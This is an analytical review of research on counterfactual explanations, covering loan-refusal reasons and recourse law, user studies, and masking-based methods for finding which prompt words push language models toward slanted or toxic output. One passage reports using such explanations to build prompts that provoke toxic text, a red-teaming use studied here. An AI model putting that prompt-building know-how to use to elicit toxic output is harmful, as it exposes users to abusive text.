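A borrower who games a model to get a loan may also suffer for it. As Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) point out in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, a default after recourse harms the borrower as well as the lender. They also argue that recourse can do damage even when people really improve. If a model is as accurate as possible, and rejected people change their features just enough to be accepted, they end up where the outcome is most uncertain. In one simulated population, the error rate rose from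 about 10% to 31% when everyone's chances improved to match their new features, and to 50% when nobody's did. Results on real data were mixed. On census data, with the method of Wachter and colleagues, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from 21% to 30%, but that of boosted decision trees fell from 15% to 5%.

But error rates are a poor measure of harm to borrowers. Someone whose chance of repaying rises from 10% to 50% is better off in that respect, although her outcome is now harder to predict. The result also depends on people stopping at the boundary, as the standard methods tell them to. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that a method could avoid the problem by taking into account the probability of a good outcome, and a 95% improvement target does this. Their argument is therefore strongest against advice aimed only at acceptance.

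Lenders can also cancel the effect of the advice by raising the approval threshold. Fokkema and colleagues show that if nobody truly improves, the same people get loans as before, and the only difference is that some of them have gone to extra trouble. If people do improve, the same people still get loans but are less likely to default. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that people may be better off in the long run with an institution that anticipates gaming. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) shows that, in a simple linear setting, one classifier can judge everyone correctly and also lead everyone who is able to improve to become qualified. Both results are theoretical, and a lender would have to know which features are causes before relying on either.

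Acceptance without improvement is easiest to justify for people the model has misjudged, but everyone else would also get the advice on how to game it. Contesting the decision is a better remedy where evidence is available. A Covid test would separate the 500 healthy visitors from the 9,500 infected ones without making the model less accurate. A refused borrower has no equivalent test, since nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

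## What happens when people are given reasons and take them as advice?

A refused borrower can rarely prove that a model was wrong about her, but the law usually entitles her to the reasons for the refusal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given applicants this right for about fifty years. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the "principal reasons", and a lender can't reply only that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

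The regulation does not require lenders to give advice. Under the commentary, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without telling an applicant that hers was too short. It may pick the factors on which she scored furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below applicants who only just passed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues faced a similar choice of comparison. Neither option shows what she could change. Still, the Senate committee predicted in its report on the 1976 amendments that applicants would benefit from learning where their credit status was deficient.

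In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of the argument over whether the General Data Protection Regulation contains a right to an explanation. The case, C-203/22, concerned a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that such a person can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might meet this requirement by telling her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court tied the right to her ability to contest the decision, and the judgment does not entitle her to advice on getting a better one.

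Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is also a right to reasons, not advice. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including those that define the category. Postponing them could delay Article 86 in practice.

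All three rules require reasons, but none requires a lender to tell applicants what to do next. People may still read the reasons as advice, and policymakers partly want them to. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) say the American notices are meant to reveal discrimination, expose errors in the data, and show people how to get a better decision. The first two purposes require an accurate account of the refusal, while the third requires information about what the applicant can change and how that would affect the decision.

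### Reasons without recourse

Cheon and colleagues show with a small invented data set how a lender can give a true reason that is useless as advice. The lender predicts repayment from two facts: whether the applicant is 60 or older, and whether she has at least $60,000 in savings. For each combination, the most accurate model predicts whichever outcome was more common:

| Age | Savings | Did not repay | Repaid | Prediction |
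|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | Under $60,000 | 40 | 10 | Will not repay |
| Under 60 | $60,000 or more | 10 | 30 | Will repay |
| 60 or older | Under $60,000 | 20 | 10 | Will not repay |
| 60 or older | $60,000 or more | 30 | 10 | Will not repay |

Suppose an older applicant with less than $60,000 in savings is refused a loan. Raising only her recorded savings, by any amount, leaves the refusal in place, and so does changing only her recorded age, but changing both reverses it. By the removal test, then, her age and savings together explain the refusal. A notice that listed savings among the reasons would be accurate, but she could spend years saving and be refused again. A younger applicant who got the same notice and saved in the same way would get the loan.

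(Regulation B doesn't let a scoring system count age against anyone aged 62 or older, so an American lender could not lawfully use this model. The same thing can happen with any feature that people can't change.)

Lenders often choose the reasons for their notices with SHAP, which ranks features by their Shapley values, or with LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one near the applicant's profile. Neither method takes into account what the applicant can do. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a *responsiveness score* instead. To compute it for one feature, list every profile the applicant could reach by changing that feature, along with any changes that must follow from it, and run the model on each:

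responsiveness = reachable profiles with the desired prediction / all reachable profiles

In their example, a lender refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. He could reduce his loans to two, one or none. The model would approve him with two or none but, oddly, not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would be enough by itself, so having a guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0 because he can't change it.

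If every feature scores 0, either the applicant can do nothing about the prediction or she has to change several features together, and the scores don't show which. Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret because they give the chance that a random change will succeed, and people don't make random changes. They also depend on which values count as reachable. If every income up to a billion dollars counted, income would score close to 1 for almost anyone a higher income would help.

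Cheon and colleagues tried SHAP, LIME and their own score on three public data sets about lending. They ruled out only changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger, and listed up to four features for each refused applicant. These are the results for logistic regression, as shares of the people refused:

| | Home-equity credit | German credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could succeed by changing one feature | 41% | 74% | 72% |
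| Would have to change several together | 37% | 18% | 12% |
| Could not succeed at all | 22% | 7% | 16% |
| Got a SHAP list on which no feature would work alone | 77% | 100% | 47% |
| The same, with unchangeable features left out | 70% | 65% | 33% |

The fourth row makes SHAP look worse than it is because it includes people who could not have succeeded by changing any single feature. Some of them might have succeeded by improving two of the listed features together. Among people who could succeed by changing one feature, the SHAP list included such a feature for about 55% in the home-equity data, 73% in Give Me Some Credit, and none in the German data. Leaving out unchangeable features helped a good deal in the German data but very little in the home-equity data. Even when people can change a feature, doing so may not change the outcome for the person who reads the notice.

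Even a responsive feature may not be much use if the notice gives only its name. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with continuous values, where the model was this time boosted decision trees, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had cut this to 66%, but not if she had cut it to 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and, if only his income changed, would have had to earn at least $581 less to be approved. Hardly anyone who saw "monthly income" on a list of reasons would guess that. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained a feature that could lead to approval when changed alone, at any value past some threshold, and in the direction people expect.

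Cheon and colleagues conclude that lenders should highlight only responsive features. If the applicant can't change the prediction, they suggest withholding the explanation and telling the developers or a regulator. This rule suits advice but is a bad way to decide which reasons to give. The older applicant in their example, who has the strongest grounds for complaint, would never learn that her age had counted against her. A lender that did this would also break Regulation B, which doesn't allow it to leave out a principal reason. Cheon and colleagues reply in part that audits and other methods can detect discrimination. An audit may well catch the problem, but the applicant can't use it to contest her own refusal unless someone tells her about it.

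### Would you tell a friend to buy an office plant?

Cheon and colleagues studied what explanations contain, not how people react to them. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments on people's reactions, which tested whether they confuse what would change a prediction with what would change the world.

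In the first, 93 people in the UK and Ireland read about a friend called Tom who wanted to increase his salary. They considered nine facts about an employee:

- level of education
- working in the public or the private sector
- hours of sleep
- owning a smart watch
- owning an office plant
- getting expensive haircuts
- wearing expensive clothes
- going skiing several times a year
- renting a penthouse

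Tešić and Hahn chose these so that some would seem to be causes of a high salary, some effects of one, and some irrelevant.

They divided the participants at random into three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The second group learned that an AI system used these facts to predict whether someone earned at least £30,000, and that it had predicted Tom did not. The third group also got a counterfactual explanation for each fact. The explanation for the plant was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned one.

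For each fact, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected employees with, say, an office plant to have higher salaries, and then rated their confidence in that answer. They also rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend that Tom get an office plant in the hope of raising his salary. Someone can sensibly give a penthouse a high expectation rating and a low recommendation rating, because people rent penthouses after they become rich.

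Learning the system's prediction raised the first rating, and adding the explanations did not raise it detectably further. The prediction alone made no detectable difference to the second rating, but people who also saw the explanations were more willing to recommend the actions. They were more willing than the second group to tell Tom to buy a plant, even though they apparently did not think plants were a better sign of a high salary than that group did.

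The increase appeared for most of the nine facts, though not for education or sector, which people already thought worth acting on. It was small, as the group people were in accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their ratings (effect size η² = .03). The explanations shifted people's judgement slightly but did not persuade most of them that plants raise salaries.

Tešić and Hahn considered the first experiment too small for an effect of this size, so they repeated it with 271 people. Half also read a warning that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it. For those who saw explanations, the warning added that the explanations were about correlations too.

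Without the note, people who saw explanations again gave higher recommendation ratings than people who saw only the prediction. This time, people who saw only the prediction also gave higher ratings than the control group, who had heard nothing about an AI system. Some of the confusion therefore seems to come from just hearing that a system uses a fact, and the explanation adds more. A warning like the note is easy to add and worth including. The note lowered the ratings of people who saw explanations to about the level of those who saw only the prediction, though they were still higher than the control group's.

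The participants only rated advice to an imaginary friend and didn't have to buy anything. Tom's request for advice also encouraged them to think about it. But a refused borrower is looking for advice too, and knows less about credit scoring than most people know about salaries. Tešić and Hahn have not tested the effect in unfamiliar subjects, but they expect it to be at least as large there, because it appeared even for facts that participants thought were poor predictors.

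Tom's case differs slightly from the borrower's. Buying the plant would change the system's prediction exactly as the explanation described, but it wouldn't help him, because he wants the salary and not the prediction. A borrower does want the output, at least at first, so she can benefit from being accepted even if her ability to repay hasn't improved.

### Following an explanation too closely

An explanation can also mislead someone who understands its purpose. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked online participants to act as career counsellors for students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in four skills. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star. The student needed to reapply successfully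 as soon as possible, because she was struggling to pay her rent and might have to drop out. Counsellors earned a bonus for a successful plan, and a larger one if the plan took less time.

Some counsellors' tasks came with a counterfactual explanation, which showed one set of star ratings that would have got the student the internship. Others came with *reason codes*, a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most to the decision. Every participant did tasks of both kinds. The model that made the decision had no data on the timetable. In half of the tasks, the student could take the courses that the explanation pointed to in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different set would have succeeded in two.

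Two further experiments compared reason codes with more detailed explanations. One used a bar chart of how much each skill mattered, and the other used two counterfactuals side by side. About 100 people took part in each experiment, and every plan that succeeded took two or three semesters:

| | Plans that succeeded | Average semesters, timetable fits | Average semesters, timetable doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
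| **First experiment** | | | |
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Upadhyay and colleagues had expected the counterfactual to produce more successful plans than the reason codes, since it spells out a profile that works. In the first experiment it made no detectable difference to success, but it made the plans slower when the timetable didn't fit the profile. Successful plans then took an average of 2.90 semesters, which means that roughly nine in ten took the full three. Most counsellors who saw a counterfactual copied its profile. Those with reason codes more often wrote about time when they explained their choices, and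 many of them moved on to the next skill if the most important one wasn't on offer until later.

When people were given a second counterfactual, more of their plans succeeded. If only one of the two profiles fitted into two semesters, they generally chose that one. But when neither fitted, they had as much trouble as before. In one such case a faster plan existed, but the person wrote that the student would be risking eviction whatever they did.

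Upadhyay and colleagues argue convincingly that real applicants nearly always have circumstances the model doesn't know about. They also argue that time is the better measure of what the student needed, but that depends on how bad it is to fail. In the third experiment, 28% of the plans based on reason codes failed, compared with 12% of those based on two counterfactuals, and the average times exclude the failed plans. A student who can reapply only once might reasonably prefer the slower, safer plan.

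The task also suited reason codes. Every extra star in any skill improved the student's chances, so a counsellor who knew which skills mattered was unlikely to recommend a change in the wrong direction. Knowing the direction would not have been enough for the applicant who had to cut her use of credit to 66% but not to 55%. A ranked list would probably have done much worse with a model like that. The experiments therefore don't show that lenders should stop giving counterfactuals, but they do show that a precise target can stop people from looking for a better route, even when they have been told to look for one and will earn more if they find it.

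Participants nevertheless preferred the more detailed explanation in all three experiments, by about three to one. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found a similar gap between liking an explanation and doing better with it. Their 127 volunteers learned to predict whether an app would judge a driver to be over the alcohol limit. Some saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Others saw causal statements, for example that he was over the limit because he had drunk five. People who saw counterfactuals were more satisfied and more trusting, but their predictions were no more accurate than those of people who saw causal statements. Asking customers which kind of notice they like is therefore a poor way to choose one.

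### Telling people what to do

If people treat explanations as advice, a lender could give them explicit advice. Singh, Dourish and colleagues call this a *directive explanation* in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021). It combines a counterfactual with a plan for achieving it. In their formal model, each action has a cost and may lead to several results with different probabilities, so the best plan depends on how likely each step is to work.

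They tested the idea on 54 people who played the part of loan officers. For each of fifteen customers, the participants ranked three messages by which they would rather send. One gave only the counterfactual, for example that the customer's income would have to be above $42,000. Another added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan. The third added a general one, such as finding ways to reduce debt. The specific action came first in 49% of the rankings, the general one in 26%, and the bare counterfactual in 25%.

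The preference depended heavily on the case. The bank refused one customer, Evan, a loan because of his $30,000 income. The directive messages suggested that he get a promotion, a better job or a second job, which many participants found condescending. One pointed out that Evan might not be able to increase his income, and preferred the plain figure because it was matter-of-fact and didn't involve his personal life. The bare counterfactual was most popular in four cases, Evan's and three in which the bank had approved the loan.

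Singh and colleagues measured what people playing lenders would like to send customers, so the results can't show whether customers would want such advice or benefit from it. The source of the advice is more revealing than the rankings. The researchers found the $42,000 by trying different incomes in a model trained on Lending Club data. They took the suggested actions from financial advice websites, because the model couldn't supply them, and wrote the final messages by hand.

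Advice also has to fit the person, and the usual measure of distance between profiles is a weak guide to what people prefer. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people pairs of ways to turn a loan refusal into an approval. The researchers had weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change, and they selected pairs that the weighted and unweighted distances ranked differently. People chose the option closer to the original application by the unweighted distance in about 64% of cases, so the weighted distance matched their choice in only about 36%. One participant would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, contrary to the researchers' ranking.

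In a follow-up study with 41 people over two days, Choudhury and colleagues estimated each person's weights from their choices. They also allowed for limits beyond which a person would reject a change, however attractive the rest of the option was. A model with both weights and limits predicted people's choices 84% of the time. This supports asking applicants about their circumstances before advising them, as Budde and colleagues propose. But the model predicted which option people would pick, and a person can find an option appealing even if she couldn't carry it out or it would do her no good.

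### Recourse as recommendation

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, argue that recourse should be treated as a problem of recommendation, not explanation. An explanation is good if it is true and helps someone understand the decision, but a recommendation has to meet other standards. For these, they draw on the *capability approach* of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be, not only by what they own or how satisfied they feel.

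By this standard, telling two applicants to earn $5,000 more gives them very different opportunities if one has a flexible job and the other looks after a sick parent.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien illustrate their standard with diversity constraints, which require a system to offer several different recommendations. Researchers normally measure difference by comparing the recommended profiles. The two counterfactuals in the internship experiments differed by that measure, but when both took three semesters, the student had no real choice about time, which was what mattered to her. Under a capability standard, the options would count as different only if at least one suited a person who was short of time.

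The best reply is in *Explanation Hacking*, a later paper by Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. They warn that once explanations have to be feasible and actionable, someone can select them for reasons that have little to do with understanding the decision. A lender that had to give an actionable explanation would tell an applicant about her savings but never about her age, so she would lack the information she needed to object.

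This is a strong argument against replacing reasons with recommendations, but it leaves room for providing both. A lender could send the principal reasons, chosen only for their accuracy, and put any advice in a separate document that has to meet the standards for advice. The two papers' arguments are then fairly compatible. If nobody expects the reasons to serve as instructions, the lender has no excuse for leaving out the ones that people can't act on. The applicant over 60 would learn that her age and savings caused the refusal, and that saving more would not change it.

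In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that recourse is valuable because people can rely on it across a range of circumstances, which helps them trust institutions and plan their lives. A single recommendation that works only if everything goes as expected helps them much less. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also worry, in a passage that Budde and colleagues quote, that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often while having the least time, money and energy to pursue it.

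A lender is poorly placed to meet these standards because it doesn't know enough about the applicant's life, she has good reasons not to tell it more, and it has its own interests. The best advice for a refused borrower may be to try another lender or not to borrow at all. Searching the inputs of one lender's model won't produce either recommendation, but a debt adviser who has read the lender's reasons could suggest both.

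## How does one find which part of a prompt caused a kind of output?

Someone writing a prompt, the text that a language model responds to, can change any word in seconds, whereas a loan applicant may need years to raise her income. Staff whose model keeps producing politically slanted articles could reword their prompts once they knew which words were responsible. The removal test is the natural way to find those words, but it is harder to carry out on a prompt than on a loan application, because removing a word can damage the sentence and the model may write something different each time it receives the same prompt.

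### What removal does to a sentence

The web page classifier that Martens and Provost studied ignored word order, so deleting one word didn't change the evidence from the others. Language models take word order into account. If someone deletes "film" from "The film is not good", the remaining text is ungrammatical, and a change in the output could come from the missing word or the broken grammar. Researchers call an input *out of distribution* if it is unlike the text the model learned from.

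There are three main ways to remove a word. For the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", an example from Goethals and colleagues, removing "horrible" could mean any of these:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Create a short story about a dog |
| Masking | Create a _ short story about a dog |
| Infilling | Create a funny short story about a dog (and versions with other likely words) |

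Early work on deletion showed that a model can stay confident after losing the words people need to answer a question. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) took a model that answers questions about a passage and repeatedly deleted the least important word of the question, as long as the answer stayed the same. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 out of 100 on such shortened questions, down from 81 on the full ones.

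In another question, about where the Broncos football team had practised, the test ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, even though nobody can tell which team the question is about without it. Feng and colleagues blame the model, not the test, because the model really was neglecting the word.

Removal can also give a word too much credit. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example of a film review that reads "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier put the probability that it was positive at 0.979. When a blank replaced the second comma, the probability fell to 0.890, though the comma says nothing about the film. Their remedy is to try every word that could fill the gap and weight each result by how likely that word is:

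P(label | text without word *i*) = Σ P(label | text with *w* in place of word *i*) · P(*w* | rest of the text)

The sum runs over all candidate words *w*. BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words, supplies the second factor. Putting "not" in the gap would cut the probability of a positive classification to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the sum. Across 500 classifications, this method gave words that people had tagged as neutral an average importance of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for replacing them with a blank.

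Unlike deletion, which shows what happens without a word, infilling shows what happens when the word is replaced with whatever writers usually put there. A very predictable word will seem unimportant, even if the model relies on it heavily, because the most likely replacement is the same word.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in a text at random and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell, taking a smaller fall as a sign that the damaged text was less unusual for the model. The best methods were replacing words with BERT's mask marker and blocking the model's attention to them. Infilling was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. This is weaker evidence against infilling than it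 seems, because the filled-in words have meanings of their own. If they make up most of a review, a "wrong" answer may be a reasonable reading of the new text.

The same paper explains what is wrong with strange inputs. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. If the training data had no blank markers, the model's response to one depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers it started from. The change in input still caused the change in output, since nothing else changed, but the result partly reflects those accidents. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend including damaged texts in the training. This made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged texts and lowered their accuracy on ordinary ones by 0.7 points on average. Only someone who trains the model can do this, so it doesn't help a company that pays to use another firm's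 model.

More recent work suggests that no single method of removal is safe. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested explanations for seven language models by keeping the fifth of the text that an explanation ranked highest and either deleting the rest or replacing it with words from other texts. It then measured how often the kept words preserved the model's prediction better than an equal number of random ones. When Llama 3.2 judged how two sentences were related, the kept words beat random ones 86% of the time under deletion but only 43% under replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figure was about 77% with either method. On long film reviews, Llama 3.2's figure was lower under deletion (71%) than under replacement (92%).

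Basu and Chakraborty tested 56 combinations with deletion, and in 18 of them the highlighted words did worse than random ones. They recommend using at least two removal methods and trusting an explanation more when the methods agree. They did not try masking on these models because, they say, it produces degenerate outputs in models that write text one word at a time.

### From a prompt to a score

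Masking is nevertheless the method that Goethals and colleagues chose for prompts. They list four obstacles to using the removal test on a language model, and they have an answer to each:

1. The output is a whole text, not a decision that either changes or stays the same. They add a classifier that reads the text and rates it for one characteristic, such as toxicity, and they treat the language model and the classifier as a single system.
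2. Most earlier methods treat the input as an unordered set of features. They let the user choose which parts of the prompt to test, such as words, sentences or entire documents.
3. Someone has to decide what takes the place of a removed part. They use underscores, though the framework also allows deletion or rewording.
4. The same prompt can lead to different texts. They run each version of the prompt many times and combine the classifier's ratings into one score.

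The fourth obstacle is that the same prompt can produce different outputs. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and used a classifier to rate the sentiment of each story. Most were negative, but some were positive. One cannot say that removing "horrible" would turn a negative story into a positive one, because running the same prompt again might do that.

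Removing "horrible" from the prompt raised the average sentiment of the stories from below zero to above zero, but plenty of them were still negative. Removing that word alone might not have been enough to make very negative stories almost never appear.

This leads to the definition of a *prompt-counterfactual explanation*, or PCE. Let *f*(*S*) be the combined score for prompt *S* over a chosen number of runs, and let *t* be a threshold. A set *E* of prompt parts is a PCE if

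*f*(*S*) > *t*,

*f*(*S* with *E* masked) ≤ *t*, and

*f*(*S* with *E*′ masked) > *t* for every proper subset *E*′ of *E*.

The last condition makes the set irreducible, as in the test for ordinary decisions. (The published algorithm requires a score strictly below the threshold, but the published results also count scores exactly on it.)

The user has to choose both the score and the threshold. An average score works for someone who wants stories to be cheerful on the whole, but not for a firm whose chatbot produces a toxic reply 3% of the time, since the average reply is already harmless. The firm would do better to count toxic replies and set a threshold near zero.

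In the dog example, the second prompt left the word out. Masking would have given the model "Create a _ short story about a dog", which shows that a word is hidden. A model might then guess the word or treat the text as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Goethals and colleagues report that markers made for masking gave results comparable to underscores, but both show that something is missing.

### The PCE-1 algorithm

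They describe their algorithm, PCE-1, as a first proof of concept. It works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt several times, rate every output and compute the combined score. If the score is not above the threshold, there is nothing to explain, so stop.
2. Mask one part of the prompt, run the new version the same number of times and record its score. Do this for every part.
3. Sort the parts by these scores, lowest first. Save each part that brought the score down to the threshold as an explanation by itself.
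4. Form sets of two or more from the remaining parts. Put smaller sets first and, among sets of equal size, those with lower scores first.
5. Mask each set in turn and run the prompt again. If a set brings the score down to the threshold, save it and discard all larger sets that contain it.
6. Stop after finding five explanations, or when the time limit of 60 seconds runs out.

PCE-1 tests all smaller sets before larger ones, so unlike the search for document classifiers, it doesn't have to check subsets afterwards. But it may run out of time before it reaches larger sets.

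Goethals and colleagues used ten runs per version of a prompt, or 100 for toxicity because toxic outputs are rare. With ten runs per version, steps 1 and 2 require 110 generated texts for a ten-word headline. If no single word is enough, testing all 45 pairs takes another 450. With 100 runs, these numbers rise to 1,100 and 4,500.

### What the explanations contained

They tried the algorithm on two freely available models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) The explanations consisted of words for political leaning and toxicity, and of sentences for sentiment:

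| Characteristic | Model | Average number of explanations (maximum 5) | Average parts per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | LLaMA | 3.06 | 1.12 words |
| | OLMo | 4.77 | 1.04 words |
| Toxicity | LLaMA | 5.00 | 1.08 words |
| | OLMo | 4.43 | 1.15 words |
| Negative sentiment | LLaMA | 2.47 | 2.16 sentences |
| | OLMo | 2.40 | 2.22 sentences |

For political leaning, the prompts were news headlines from left, centre and right outlets. The models continued each headline into a story, and a classifier called PoliticalBiasBERT labelled the story left, centre or right. The researchers chose headlines that mostly led to right-leaning stories and looked for words that, when masked, reduced such stories to at most five in ten. They stress that choosing the right over the left was arbitrary.

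One headline was "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". Both models continued it with a right-leaning story in eight of ten runs, but the explanations differed:

| Model | Masked words | Right-leaning stories after masking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | RFK | 3 of 10 |
| | accusation, after | 3 of 10 |
| OLMo | Trump | 0 of 10 |
| | 'Democrat | 0 of 10 |
| | accusation | 0 of 10 |
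| | challenges | 1 of 10 |
| | to | 1 of 10 |

One might expect some of these words, such as "Trump" and "Democrat", to affect a story's politics, but not others, such as "to". Goethals and colleagues consider the unexpected words arguably more valuable, because nobody would have found them by reading the headline.

To test whether the explanations held for new headlines, the researchers ranked words by how often they appeared in explanations relative to headlines. From 21,382 headlines they had not yet analysed, they then picked the 100 richest in the top 20 words. OLMo continued these with right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines (*p* = 0.008).

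The explanations therefore pick out words that help predict the leaning of new stories, but this doesn't show that the words cause it. The top words included "Netanyahu" and "Trump", and headlines that contain them differ from random ones in subject as well as wording. A more direct test of cause would have been to mask the words in the new headlines and compare the effect with that of masking random words. The researchers did replace the words with synonyms, but that adds new words as well as removing the old ones.

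The toxicity test started with 1,000 short text fragments from a collection made to provoke toxic replies. Most of the fragments never produced any toxic text. The fragment "That it's led by a 'band of merry Trump-" led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with LLaMA, but only 3 of 100 with OLMo. Masking "a", "band", "of" or "merry" reduced LLaMA's count to zero. Another fragment, about a cute little girl and her piglet, led to toxic text in 26 runs with OLMo and 2 with LLaMA. Masking "piglet" reduced OLMo's count to 1.

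They also tested whether the explanations could help people who deliberately look for prompts that make a model misbehave. New prompts built around five random words from the explanations led to toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built around five random words from the most toxic fragments and 0.6% for the original collection. If each figure is based on 100 prompts, as the description suggests, the gap between 3.0% and 2.3% could easily be chance.

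For sentiment, the prompts were long passages for the models to continue. One parodied an argument about rights by applying it to dog ownership. Both models responded with very negative text, scoring 0.96 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the most negative. Masking the sentences "Any infringement on dog ownership is immoral" and "Any use of coercion against a person's dog is immoral" together reduced both scores to zero. These results are easier to understand than many of the one-word explanations, perhaps because masking a complete sentence leaves the others intact.

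### Lucky runs and broken sentences

Ten runs are few enough for chance to produce explanations. Suppose that masking a word has no effect at all. Ten new stories will still sometimes contain five or fewer right-leaning ones:

| True share of right-leaning stories | Chance that one word passes by luck | Chance that at least one of ten words does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 99% |
| 70% | 15% | 80% |
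| 80% | 3% | 28% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% |

The explanations that only just reach the threshold are therefore doubtful when the original score was 6 or 7 out of 10. The same is true for toxicity when the original count was barely above the limit of 5 in 100. A prompt with a true rate of 6% has a 44% chance of producing 5 or fewer toxic outputs in 100 when rerun unchanged. Rerunning each successful version with fresh samples would catch many of these cases with little extra computation.

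Luck can't explain the scores of zero, because a model that writes right-leaning stories 70% of the time would write none in ten runs only about six times in a million. Masking must have had some effect, though not necessarily by hiding what the word meant. OLMo continued the headline "Boeing whistleblower from Kansas is 2nd to die in past 2 months" with a right-leaning story in seven of ten runs. Masking any one of "from", "is", "2nd", "to" or "die" reduced this to zero. These words probably didn't each tilt the story to the right. More likely, an underscore anywhere in the headline led the model to write a different kind of text.

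The published results don't settle this, because the algorithm returns at most five explanations. OLMo's average of 4.77 for political leaning means the algorithm usually reached the limit, and masking a sixth or seventh word might have removed the leaning too. If masking almost any word removes it, the explanations still meet the definition, but they don't single out particular words. Reporting the score for every masked word would show how often this happens, and repeating the test with deletion or infilling would show which words matter regardless of the method.

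The threshold also affects which words count. If it had been two right-leaning stories in ten instead of five, neither of LLaMA's explanations for the RFK headline would have qualified, while all five of OLMo's would have. Every explanation also depends on the classifier as well as the language model. LLaMA's stories about a rise in the Dow Jones index counted as right-leaning in eight of ten runs, which may reflect the classifier, PoliticalBiasBERT, as much as the stories.

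Both language models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and explanations don't transfer well from one model to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how different models respond to the same deletions. The median agreement between models was .168 for single words and .451 for sentences. A firm that can't afford thousands of tests on a large model would learn little about it from a small model's word-level explanations, and somewhat more from its sentence-level ones.

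The number of runs needed grows quickly with the length of the prompt. Goethals and colleagues suggest searching by chapter first, then by section, sentence and word. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) proposes saving runs by using the responses so far to choose what to remove next. Either approach could miss causes in separate parts of a document that matter only in combination.

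Sometimes the search finds no explanation, as when LLaMA continued the headline "NPR editor who alleged left-wing bias at network suspended" with a right-leaning story in all ten runs. Goethals and colleagues point out that if a model leans one way whatever the prompt, no masking will help, and that this is informative because it places the cause in the model. The same difficulty arises with default decisions by ordinary classifiers. But the search may also have run out of time, or the headline may contain so much evidence that one would have to mask most of it. Running the model on unrelated prompts would help. With random headlines, OLMo leaned right 38.3% of the time, so a good part of what it did with the selected headlines was its usual behaviour.

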